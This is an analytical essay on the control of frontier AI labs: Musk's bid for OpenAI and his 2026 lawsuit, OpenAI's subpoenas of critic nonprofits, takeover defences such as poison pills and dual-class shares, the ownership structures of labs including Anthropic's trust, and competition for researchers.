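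The board still had to hold a formal review and pay for legal and financial analysis. OpenAI was raising money at the time, and some investors had insisted on the right to drop funding commitments, or get their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. A long enough delay could therefore have cost OpenAI money it had already raised.

It is unclear whether the bid changed the terms. OpenAI gave up the original plan in May 2025, and the nonprofit kept control. When the restructuring closed that October, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, more than Musk had offered, at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. But the company's value had risen a great deal, and the two attorneys general had been negotiating with OpenAI throughout. Soon after the bid, OpenAI reportedly considered giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights to block a hostile buyer.

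### Was the bid a sham?

OpenAI argued that Musk's bid for it was not serious. It pointed out that his lawyer gave the bid letter to *The Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board, and argued that the price was a joke about a character in one of Musk's favourite science fiction novels. Ron Baron, one of the investors, said on CNBC that he had committed only $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. By OpenAI's account, Baron also suggested that the purpose was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Asked Mark Zuckerberg to Join OpenAI Buying Bid* quotes Altman as saying in the month of the bid that Musk was "probably just trying to slow us down".

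Musk gave the jury a different reason. He testified that OpenAI's leaders "were trying to steal a charity" and that he and his investors were trying to stop them, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, made the argument more precisely, saying that Altman was "on both sides of the table". Altman ran the operating company and sat on the board of the nonprofit that was giving up its interest. People in that position may set the price too low, and an outside bid is one way to check. If the nonprofit's interest was undervalued, a higher price would have helped the charity at the expense of OpenAI's investors, whatever Musk's motives were.

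Birchall was a poor witness for this, however. He said he would struggle to separate what he knew about the bid from what lawyers had told him. AIChief reported that the judge questioned him herself after the jury had left for the day, and that he could not remember discussing the bid with Musk. Musk may have left the details to his lawyers, but it is surprising that his own money manager could not remember discussing a $97 billion offer with him.

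The best evidence from the time is an exchange of texts on 3 February 2025, a week before the letter. Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whether he was "open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP" with him and others. Zuckerberg offered to discuss it live, and Musk said he would call the next day (Rogelberg, 2026, *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*). Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter. OpenAI first disclosed the approach in August 2025, citing Musk's sworn answers to its questions.

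The texts suggest that Musk wanted real money behind the bid, which counts against the simplest version of OpenAI's claim. They also make his charitable explanation less convincing, because they show two of OpenAI's competitors discussing how to buy its intellectual property. According to the August filing, one of them, Meta, was also offering leading researchers pay packages of $100 million or more and trying to hire OpenAI's staff. However, the charity would have had $97 billion to spend if the sale had gone through.

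Musk's lawyers objected that the messages had nothing to do with his claims and would only prejudice the jury. According to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a magistrate judge had already postponed OpenAI's requests for more evidence about the bid and Meta's role. So the public does not know whether the two men spoke on the phone or, if they did, what they said.

In February 2025, Musk's lawyers offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. The offer is consistent with wanting to own OpenAI's technology at that price and with wanting the restructuring to fail. Musk would probably have welcomed either outcome, though the purchase slightly more.

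### What the lawsuit asked for

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He filed a broader federal case two months later. In November 2024 he asked the court to stop the restructuring while the case continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025.

The main claim in the 2026 trial was breach of charitable trust. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million and argued that the money came with an enforceable promise to use it for a charitable purpose. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Mekelburg and Burnson reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026) that he had dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial.

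In January 2026, Musk's lawyers asked for $79 billion to $134 billion, a range from an economist they had hired, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). By the trial, most reports gave the figure as $150 billion, which Musk wanted the court to direct to a charitable trust. He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman from the board. In April he also asked it to remove Altman as chief executive, and OpenAI objected that this came only weeks before the trial, Perlman reported in *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* (2026).

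If the court had granted everything Musk wanted, OpenAI would have lost its chief executive and its legal structure at the same time, and a competitor would have caused a governance crisis through a court order. That was never very likely. *'Constantly Shifting'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers doubted she had the authority to grant what he wanted.

### A verdict about the calendar

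On 18 May 2026, after 11 days of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims unanimously because he had sued too late. The verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict at once. She said that substantial evidence supported it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

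The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise, or whether Musk had sued to hurt a competitor. The verdict bears a little on his motives. A time limit like this usually starts when a person knows, or should know, the facts behind the complaint, and Goldman reported that the limit here was three years. The jurors apparently thought Musk could have sued well before he did, and he owned a competitor by the time he sued. His explanation was that he had come to distrust his co-founders "by degrees".

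Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In mid-June The Next Web (2026) still described the appeal as planned. It would be hard to win, because the timing was a question of fact and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's factual findings.

OpenAI's counterclaims have not settled the question either. OpenAI accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its business relationships, mainly through the takeover bid. In August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to dismiss these claims. The law largely protects what people say as part of a lawsuit, but she held that Musk's publicity for the bid was too loosely connected to the litigation to qualify, according to Mealey's' *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). At that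 stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that both sides' remaining claims were still undecided when the trial ended.

Musk's company xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). It was the second time the case had failed, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026).

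| Dispute | Main accusation | Last reported position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk's claims at the 2026 trial | OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust and enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help | Rejected as too late in May 2026; Musk said he would appeal |
| Musk's other claims | Various, set aside so that the main ones could go to trial sooner | Undecided when the trial ended |
| OpenAI's counterclaims | Musk made a sham bid to disrupt its business | Survived a motion to dismiss in August 2025; undecided when the trial ended |
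| xAI's trade-secret case | OpenAI got secrets through a former xAI engineer | Dismissed in June 2026; xAI appealed in July |

### What losing cases can still do

Musk gained a lot from the suit even though he did not win it. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal. In September the court ordered it to produce key planning documents for the restructuring. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that these could influence a future takeover bid by Musk, Law360 reported.

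The trial exhibits brought the crisis of 2023 back into the news two and a half years after it ended. They covered Sutskever's memo, Murati's doubts and Microsoft's texts about directors. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches about AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that OpenAI left the trial with "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently on the public record. Goldman's colleague Jeremy Kahn had long assumed that, in this case, "the lawsuit itself was the whole point".

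The damage to OpenAI's business is harder to find. The restructuring closed while Musk's suit was pending. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between his 2024 complaint and the trial, so the suit apparently did not worry investors much. If Musk hoped to stop OpenAI from growing, he failed. The company might still have raised money on better terms without the suit, and its managers certainly lost time to depositions.

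Most of the embarrassing documents also came from OpenAI's own people. A competitor can force a company to disclose what its directors wrote about its chief executive, but this only does harm if they wrote something damaging. The lawsuit prolonged the crisis because the board and executives had left so many embarrassing documents for the lawyers to find.

### Defending a charity or fighting a competitor?

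There are good reasons to treat Musk's suit as legitimate enforcement. He co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, and he asked for the money to go to charity instead of to himself. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI and Microsoft's final attempt to avoid a trial, which she would not have done if the claim had been clearly baseless. People with no stake in xAI also objected to the restructuring, and the attorneys general won concessions before they let it go ahead.

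A charity's promises are hard to enforce. The public usually cannot sue, attorneys general have limited staff, and few donors could afford years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. A wealthy competitor may be the only private party willing to pay for such a case.

The evidence on the other side mostly concerns what Musk himself wanted from OpenAI. In 2015 he wrote that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better than a pure nonprofit. OpenAI quoted a 2017 message in which he said he would "unequivocally have initial control" of a proposed for-profit company. According to evidence described by Local News Matters, he knew about the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019, declined to invest, and said he was "supportive in spirit". He then founded a for-profit competitor. California's attorney general declined to join his suit in 2025, and Musk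 replied that the office had misunderstood the suit.

Musk may have wanted both to protect the charity and to help his own AI company, xAI, and a court does not require a plaintiff to be selfless. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, which met much of his stated complaint. He still filed an amended complaint later that month and asked for Altman's removal the following spring. Someone who thought Altman was dishonest might reasonably have continued because he didn't trust Altman's promises. But each step also suited xAI, and it is hard to name one that hurt the company, apart from legal fees. Competition was probably a large part of Musk's motive, though his complaint about the charity may still have been right.

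### Blaming a rival for other people's criticism

OpenAI had good reason to suspect Musk, and in 2025 it began to suspect some of its other critics of working with him. In October, NBC News reported that OpenAI's lawyers had used the Musk case to send subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. The nonprofits included Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Several of the nonprofits had opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

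Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinnertime to serve him legal papers. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and asked about SB 53, a state AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said the company had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. Both men said Musk did not fund them.

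Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas, noting that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. He said it was fair to ask who was paying for such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. That was a reasonable question to ask an organisation that had chosen to take part in the case, but a few bank records and a sworn statement would have been enough to answer most of it. Messages about a state safety bill had little to do with who paid Encode, and a list of journalists would mainly have shown OpenAI who was talking about the company.

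OpenAI's subpoenas, which sought evidence of a competitor's influence, drew public criticism from one of its own senior employees. Joshua Achiam, who led the company's work on its mission, wrote that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Musk's involvement also hurt these nonprofits. After he sued, anyone who thought the restructuring was bad for the public was on the same side as the owner of xAI, and OpenAI could ask whether they were working for him. A group with a handful of employees then had to find a lawyer and search its files to show that it had formed its opinion independently.

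## Could an investor take over a frontier lab?

Musk's bid for OpenAI failed once the board refused it. At an ordinary listed company, a buyer can often continue after the board refuses by asking the shareholders directly for their shares or votes.

### How outsiders win control

In a tender offer, a buyer invites all shareholders to sell at a fixed price, usually well above the market price. Under US rules, the offer must stay open for at least 20 business days. If shareholders with more than half of the votes accept, the buyer can elect a new board. A tender offer is expensive. It is also hard to prepare in secret, because anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it within five business days. A competitor would also need approval from antitrust regulators, and a foreign buyer might have to pass a security review.

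In a proxy contest, an investor campaigns for shareholders' votes to replace directors, which takes far less money than buying a controlling stake. Most shareholders vote by proxy, sending in instructions instead of attending the meeting, and both sides canvass for those instructions. Since 2022, US rules have put both sides' candidates on the same voting card, so a shareholder can support one challenger without supporting the whole slate. This probably makes it easier for an investor to win a seat or two, but it does little to help them replace the entire board.

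Activist investors usually stop well short of taking control. They buy a small stake, criticise the managers in public, and threaten a proxy contest unless the company changes its strategy or appoints a director they like. Many campaigns end in a settlement. A small stake can be enough because a few fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, hold large blocks of nearly every big American company. An activist that persuades them needs few votes of its own.

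### How boards defend themselves

A poison pill lets every shareholder except a hostile buyer purchase new shares at a discount. A board can usually adopt one overnight, without a shareholder vote. Suppose a company has 100 shares at $10 each, and its pill takes effect when anyone owns 15% of them. If a buyer acquires 15 shares, worth $150, the owners of the other 85 may buy one new share at $5 for each share they hold.

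If they all do, the company takes in $425 and has 185 shares. It is now worth $1,425, or about $7.70 a share. The buyer's 15 shares now make up about 8.1% of the company instead of 15%, and are worth about $116. The other shareholders gain the $34 that the buyer loses.

Real pills are usually harsher, because they let shareholders buy several cheap shares for each one they already own. Buyers therefore almost never cross the threshold. One exception was the software company Trilogy, which deliberately triggered a pill at a smaller company, Selectica, in 2008. Trilogy's stake fell from 6.7% to 3.3%.

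The directors can cancel a poison pill at any time, so a buyer who replaces the directors can remove it. But if the board is staggered, only about a third of the directors stand for election each year, so the buyer needs two annual meetings to win a majority.

Air Products, an industrial gas company, faced both defences when it tried to buy its competitor Airgas. Its nominees won three seats on Airgas's staggered board in September 2010. But they soon agreed with the other directors that Air Products' offer of $70 a share was too low, since their duty was to Airgas, not to Air Products. A Delaware court let the board keep its poison pill in February 2011, and Air Products gave up. Five years later, Airgas's shareholders sold to another buyer for $143 a share.

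Shares with extra votes are a stronger defence because they do not depend on delay. If the founders hold more than half of the votes, an outsider could buy every other share and still not elect a single director. Such shares have become more common. Of the US companies that went public in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Among technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 out of 31 did.

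Lichtenberg also cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that extra votes help a company, because the founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on them.

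### ExxonMobil and Twitter

Engine No. 1, a new investment firm in San Francisco, owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, a stake worth roughly $40 million, when it began a campaign in December 2020. It argued that Exxon had invested badly and had no serious plan for a fall in demand for oil, and it nominated four people for the 12-member board. The campaign cost about $12.5 million. In May 2021 shareholders elected three of the nominees. BlackRock voted for three of the four and Vanguard for two, and large public pension funds in California and New York also supported the challenge.

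Exxon was financially weak at the time but did not have a governance crisis. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, had been in the job since 2017 and kept it afterwards. The company lost $22.4 billion in 2020, its first annual loss in decades, and dropped out of the Dow Jones index of leading American companies that August. This gave fund managers who normally side with a company's management a commercial reason not to. Engine No. 1 could also point out that its nominees had worked in energy, while few of Exxon's outside directors had.

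Twitter did have a leadership weakness. Its founder Jack Dorsey had resigned as chief executive in November 2021, and his successor, Parag Agrawal, had been in the job for only two months when Musk started buying shares. Twitter also had only one class of stock, so Dorsey could not have used extra votes to block a sale even if he had wanted to.

Musk disclosed a stake of about 9% in Twitter on 4 April 2022. The board offered him a seat if he agreed to keep his stake below 15%, and he accepted, then declined. On 14 April he offered $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion for the company. The directors adopted a poison pill with a 15% threshold the next day. Ten days later they agreed to sell to him at his original price.

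As designed, Twitter's poison pill kept Musk from taking control through the stock market or a tender offer without the board's consent, and gave the directors time to look for a better offer and see whether he had the money. On 21 April he disclosed $46.5 billion in financing. No other buyer had come forward, and Twitter's shares had closed at $39.31 on the last trading day before he revealed his stake. If the directors had rejected his offer of $54.20 a share, they would have had to explain to shareholders how an untested chief executive would make the company worth more.

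Dorsey made the board's position worse. In March 2022, while still a director, he texted Musk that he had tried to get Musk onto the board when the activist fund Elliott arrived in 2020, and that the board's refusal was about the time he decided he had to leave. In April he wrote publicly that the board had "consistently been the dysfunction of the company". Musk later tried to withdraw, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, which he did in October 2022. The lawsuit made some of their private texts public.

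It is hard to know how much this mattered. The price was probably more important, since many boards with a popular chief executive would also have accepted a 38% premium in a falling market. But a founder who opposed the sale could have rallied employees and shareholders against it, and Musk knew Dorsey would not.

### What larger samples show

Research suggests that poor performance attracts activist investors, though they seem to avoid companies in real trouble. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) covers about 1,000 American campaigns between 2001 and 2006. The typical target was profitable but had a low share price relative to its assets. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) covers about 2,000 campaigns between 1994 and 2007. The targets had been doing worse before the activist arrived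 and did better in the five years afterwards. Some of that recovery might have happened anyway, because companies often improve after a few bad years.

There is much less evidence that a chief executive's departure attracts activists. The best-established pattern, found by Brav and colleagues, is that chief executives are more likely to leave after a campaign has started. It would be hard to show that departures cause campaigns, because a board that expects an activist may dismiss its chief executive first, and bad results can cause both. A departure might even deter an activist, because shareholders tend to give a new chief executive some time. The claim that an activist will attack a company because its leader has just left is therefore only an inference.

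Researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether staggered boards are good for shareholders. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examined hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. It found that a staggered board a bidder could not easily get around raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%, and lowered its shareholders' returns by 8% to 10% in the nine months after the bid. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) found that companies with staggered boards were worth less in general.

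However, weak companies may be more likely to want the protection of a staggered board. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) dealt with this by following the same companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards. It found no sign that the boards reduced value, and some sign that they raised it at innovative companies and at those that depend heavily on relationships with staff, customers or suppliers. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, 2018) then found no significant effect in either direction after controlling for other differences.

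Frontier labs are highly innovative and depend heavily on their staff, so the findings of Cremers and colleagues are the most relevant. They suggest that protecting a lab's board from a quick takeover may not cost shareholders much. However, none of these studies covers a company that has given permanent control to a trust or nonprofit, which is a much stronger barrier than making an outsider wait two years.

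### Labs that belong to their founders

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, and together have slightly more than half of all votes. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders could decide a vote. Meta is also publicly traded and has a similar share structure, but only one founder controls it. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the company and has about 60% of the votes.

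At Meta and Alphabet, the shares with extra votes generally become ordinary shares when their owners sell them. A buyer therefore cannot acquire the extra votes by buying Zuckerberg's or Page's shares, and would have to persuade the founders to vote for a sale of the whole company.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, according to earlier filings with the Federal Communications Commission. The shares sold in June were about 4% of the company, so he almost certainly still has a majority of the votes, and an outsider would need his agreement to take over xAI.

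These labs can lose staff, customers or money in a crisis, but it is usually clear who makes the final decision. Shareholders can't remove the founder even if they revolt, which makes the labs hard to take over but also means that nobody can remove a founder who ought to go.

### OpenAI and its Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, so an investor who bought every other owner's shares, including Microsoft's, would still have no right to appoint one. The Foundation's safety committee can also veto safety-related decisions, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

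After Musk's bid, OpenAI considered giving its nonprofit special voting rights, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025. Under the restructuring plan at that time, the nonprofit was going to give up control, and a hostile buyer might eventually have outvoted it. OpenAI dropped that plan in May, and the nonprofit kept the sole right to choose the board, which is a stronger protection than extra votes would have been.

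A handful of people therefore control OpenAI. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so an outsider who persuaded most of them would have won over both boards. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has written a paper on these structures with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that the directors were hardly more constrained than those who dismissed Altman in 2023. Altman clearly had a large part in choosing the current board, though Fried went a little too far in saying that Altman had chosen it himself, since D'Angelo stayed on from the old board and Altman accepted Summers reluctantly.

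The terms might change if OpenAI wants to sell shares to the public. If OpenAI's structure would lower the price investors would pay, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement but had not decided on timing, and AllMind quotes the company saying "it may be a while".

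### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders choose the other three through their special share.

The control held by Anthropic's founders depends little on how much of the company they own. By Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but their special share would keep its votes if they did. The founders wanted the extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to people who spoke to The Information for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.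 The arrangement is modeled on that of the data analysis company Palantir, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

A hostile buyer would have to spend a huge amount for a minority of the votes. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The ordinary shares together carry at most 49.9% of the general vote, and even a majority of that vote elects only three directors.

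Persuading trustees would be cheaper. One of the trust's five seats was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Three trustees could therefore fill the empty seat and, over time, choose most of Anthropic's board.

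The trustees own no stake, so an investor cannot win them over by raising the price and would have to convince them that a change would serve the company's mission. The trustees also have less direct power than their right to choose directors suggests, because they do not manage the company or set its strategy, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. An investor who persuaded the trustees would still depend on the directors they appoint, who may disagree with the trustees, as Air Products' nominees at Airgas disagreed with Air Products.

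### How could someone change the trust?

The rules for overriding the trustees are the least clear part of Anthropic's structure. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found nothing in the charter in force in early October that would let other shareholders remove the trust's powers without its consent. Turning the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trustees' agreement and large majorities of several shareholder classes. Any way around the trustees would have to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

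*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust, gives a partial description of it. A supermajority of stockholders (well above half the votes) acts as a check on the trustees, and the required share grows over time. Fried and Reiter call this arrangement better than OpenAI's. Fried thinks trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will probably back off before doing anything extreme.

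The stock market listing seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. Anthropic created special shares for employees that carry votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, an outside investor who wants to remove the trustees must first win over the founders and much of the staff. That would protect Anthropic from a hostile buyer, but it would also weaken the trust in disputes it might have to settle, such as a disagreement with the founders about safety.

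### When Anthropic's founders disagree

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote their special share, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. But if no four agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. An investor who won most of the ordinary votes would then win the general vote and any of the three non-trust seats up for election.

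With seven founders, a deadlock can happen only if someone abstains or the founders split among more than two options. If one founder left, a three-to-three split would be enough. Lichtenberg reported that the special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then control those three seats permanently, and a proxy contest at Anthropic would be much like one at Exxon.

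The trust would still choose a majority of the board if it kept its seats filled, which it has not always done. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found in October that nobody had replaced him. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario and Daniela Amodei. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so the trust had lost its working majority just by being slow to fill a seat.

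| Lab | Who can remove the directors | What a buyer would need | Stock market listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin together, through Alphabet | Agreement of both founders, or of one founder and many other shareholders | Alphabet, since 2004 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg's agreement | Since 2012 |
| xAI | Almost certainly Musk, through SpaceX | Musk's agreement | SpaceX, since June 2026 |
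| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Agreement of most of the Foundation's directors | Draft filing in June 2026, no date set |
| Anthropic | The trust for four seats; mainly the founders for three | Agreement of most trustees and at least four founders | Since November 2026 |

No investor can take over any of these five labs by buying shares alone. The founder-controlled labs can change hands only if their founders agree, and OpenAI and Anthropic can change hands only if a small group with a public mission agrees. A conventional activist's best chance would be a split or a wave of departures among Anthropic's founders, but even then the activist could win only a minority of board seats.

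### Pressure without votes

Investors who cannot win a vote sometimes get what they want anyway. In October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter published a letter urging Mark Zuckerberg to cut Meta's staff by at least 20% and spend less on virtual reality. About two weeks later, Meta announced 11,000 job cuts. The hedge fund TCI made similar demands of Alphabet that November, and Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023. Neither investor could have outvoted the founders. The letters may have changed little, since most large technology companies were cutting jobs that winter, but managers who pay their staff in shares have a reason to listen to unhappy investors.

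Owners can also work around people they cannot remove. Fried and Reiter use the example of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000 on terms that gave independent directors authority over its social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end the company's licence in Israel. Gioino reported that Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, though a fall that large probably had other causes too. Activist investors also got involved. The directors kept their seats, but Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights in 2022 and later spun off its entire ice cream business.

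Cloud companies and chipmakers have more specific leverage over Anthropic. According to Zinner, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the public offering. Five of these seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity.

Anthropic's contracts specify when it can draw on promised financing, which deliveries trigger a payment, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Zinner adds that these contractual rights don't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

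The threat to withhold money from Anthropic is weaker than it was before the listing. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its first filing, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Its contracts required it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. Google's purchase also turned $10 billion of conditional financing into cash that Google can't take back. For the next year or so, a supplier could probably do more harm by delivering chips late than by refusing a loan.

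A large shareholder can also sell. Amazon's stake was worth more than $200 billion in late November, and a quick sale would push down the share price and the value of employees' stock. Amazon's non-voting shares would generally become voting shares if sold to an unrelated buyer. That would matter little while the founders were united, but if they were deadlocked or had mostly left, the buyer could have a large say in three of Anthropic's seven board seats.

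## When staff revolt or resign, who benefits?

A competitor that cannot buy control of a frontier lab can still hire its researchers, and needs only their consent to do so. California, where most American labs have their main offices, enforces almost no contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday.

### Why a few researchers have so much power

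A leading researcher's value depends on how much the lab spends on building and training models. Google plans to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to The Week's *Google* (2026). If one person's ideas saved a tenth of a percent of that, they would be worth about $205 million. Not all of the money is for AI, and nobody can know who will have the best ideas, but this estimate helps explain why some pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab also cannot easily train replacements, because people learn to manage very large training runs by working on them, and only a few companies run them.

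Curi reported that the best researchers also get favorable vesting schedules, which generally let them own their shares sooner. Labs offer these terms to attract recruits, but a researcher who already owns the shares gives up less by leaving, so a competitor can hire them away for less money.

This power may not last. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by employees of the leading labs, states that these labs believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a threat to resign will probably carry less weight in a few years. Researchers who want to change a lab's policies have a reason to speak up while the lab still needs them.

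### How a dispute makes hiring cheaper

Suppose a researcher's pay and unvested shares are worth P, and that loyalty to colleagues, the mission and the leadership is worth another A. The researcher would also want C to make up for the trouble and lost time of moving. A competitor whose mission and colleagues are worth B to the researcher must then offer at least P + A + C − B.

Suppose, using invented figures, that P is $20 million, A is $10 million, C is $2 million and B is $5 million. The competitor then has to pay $27 million per person. If a dispute cuts A to $1 million, and doubts about the company's future cut P to $18 million, the price falls to $16 million, about 41% less. The competitor would save $220 million on a team of 20. Nobody puts a dollar value on loyalty, but people do turn down higher offers because of it.

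The employer can raise pay in response, but it doesn't know who is about to leave. It may have to pay hundreds of people more to keep a dozen, whereas its competitor pays only the people it hires.

A dispute about safety mainly helps competitors that departing researchers think are safer. In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI. He said the company had neglected safety and given his team too little computing power. He joined Anthropic within two weeks and still worked there when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Sutskever left OpenAI the same week and soon co-founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence.

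In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft (The Japan Times, 2023), but almost none of them had to go. Fewer people left from the other side of the dispute, and they left later. Jan Leike's move to Anthropic is probably the clearest case of a competitor gaining a senior researcher after a governance crisis, although he complained about resources and priorities and might have left without the crisis.

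### Meta's recruitment drive

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo on 30 June, Zuckerberg named 11 other recruits, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and that the company was reviewing its pay.

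OpenAI was still arguing with regulators about its restructuring when Meta was recruiting, but nobody disputed who ran the company. Meta was the one in a weak position, because its latest models had disappointed. It was competing for staff as companies normally do, but at extremely high pay, partly because it could not count on anyone being angry with their employer.

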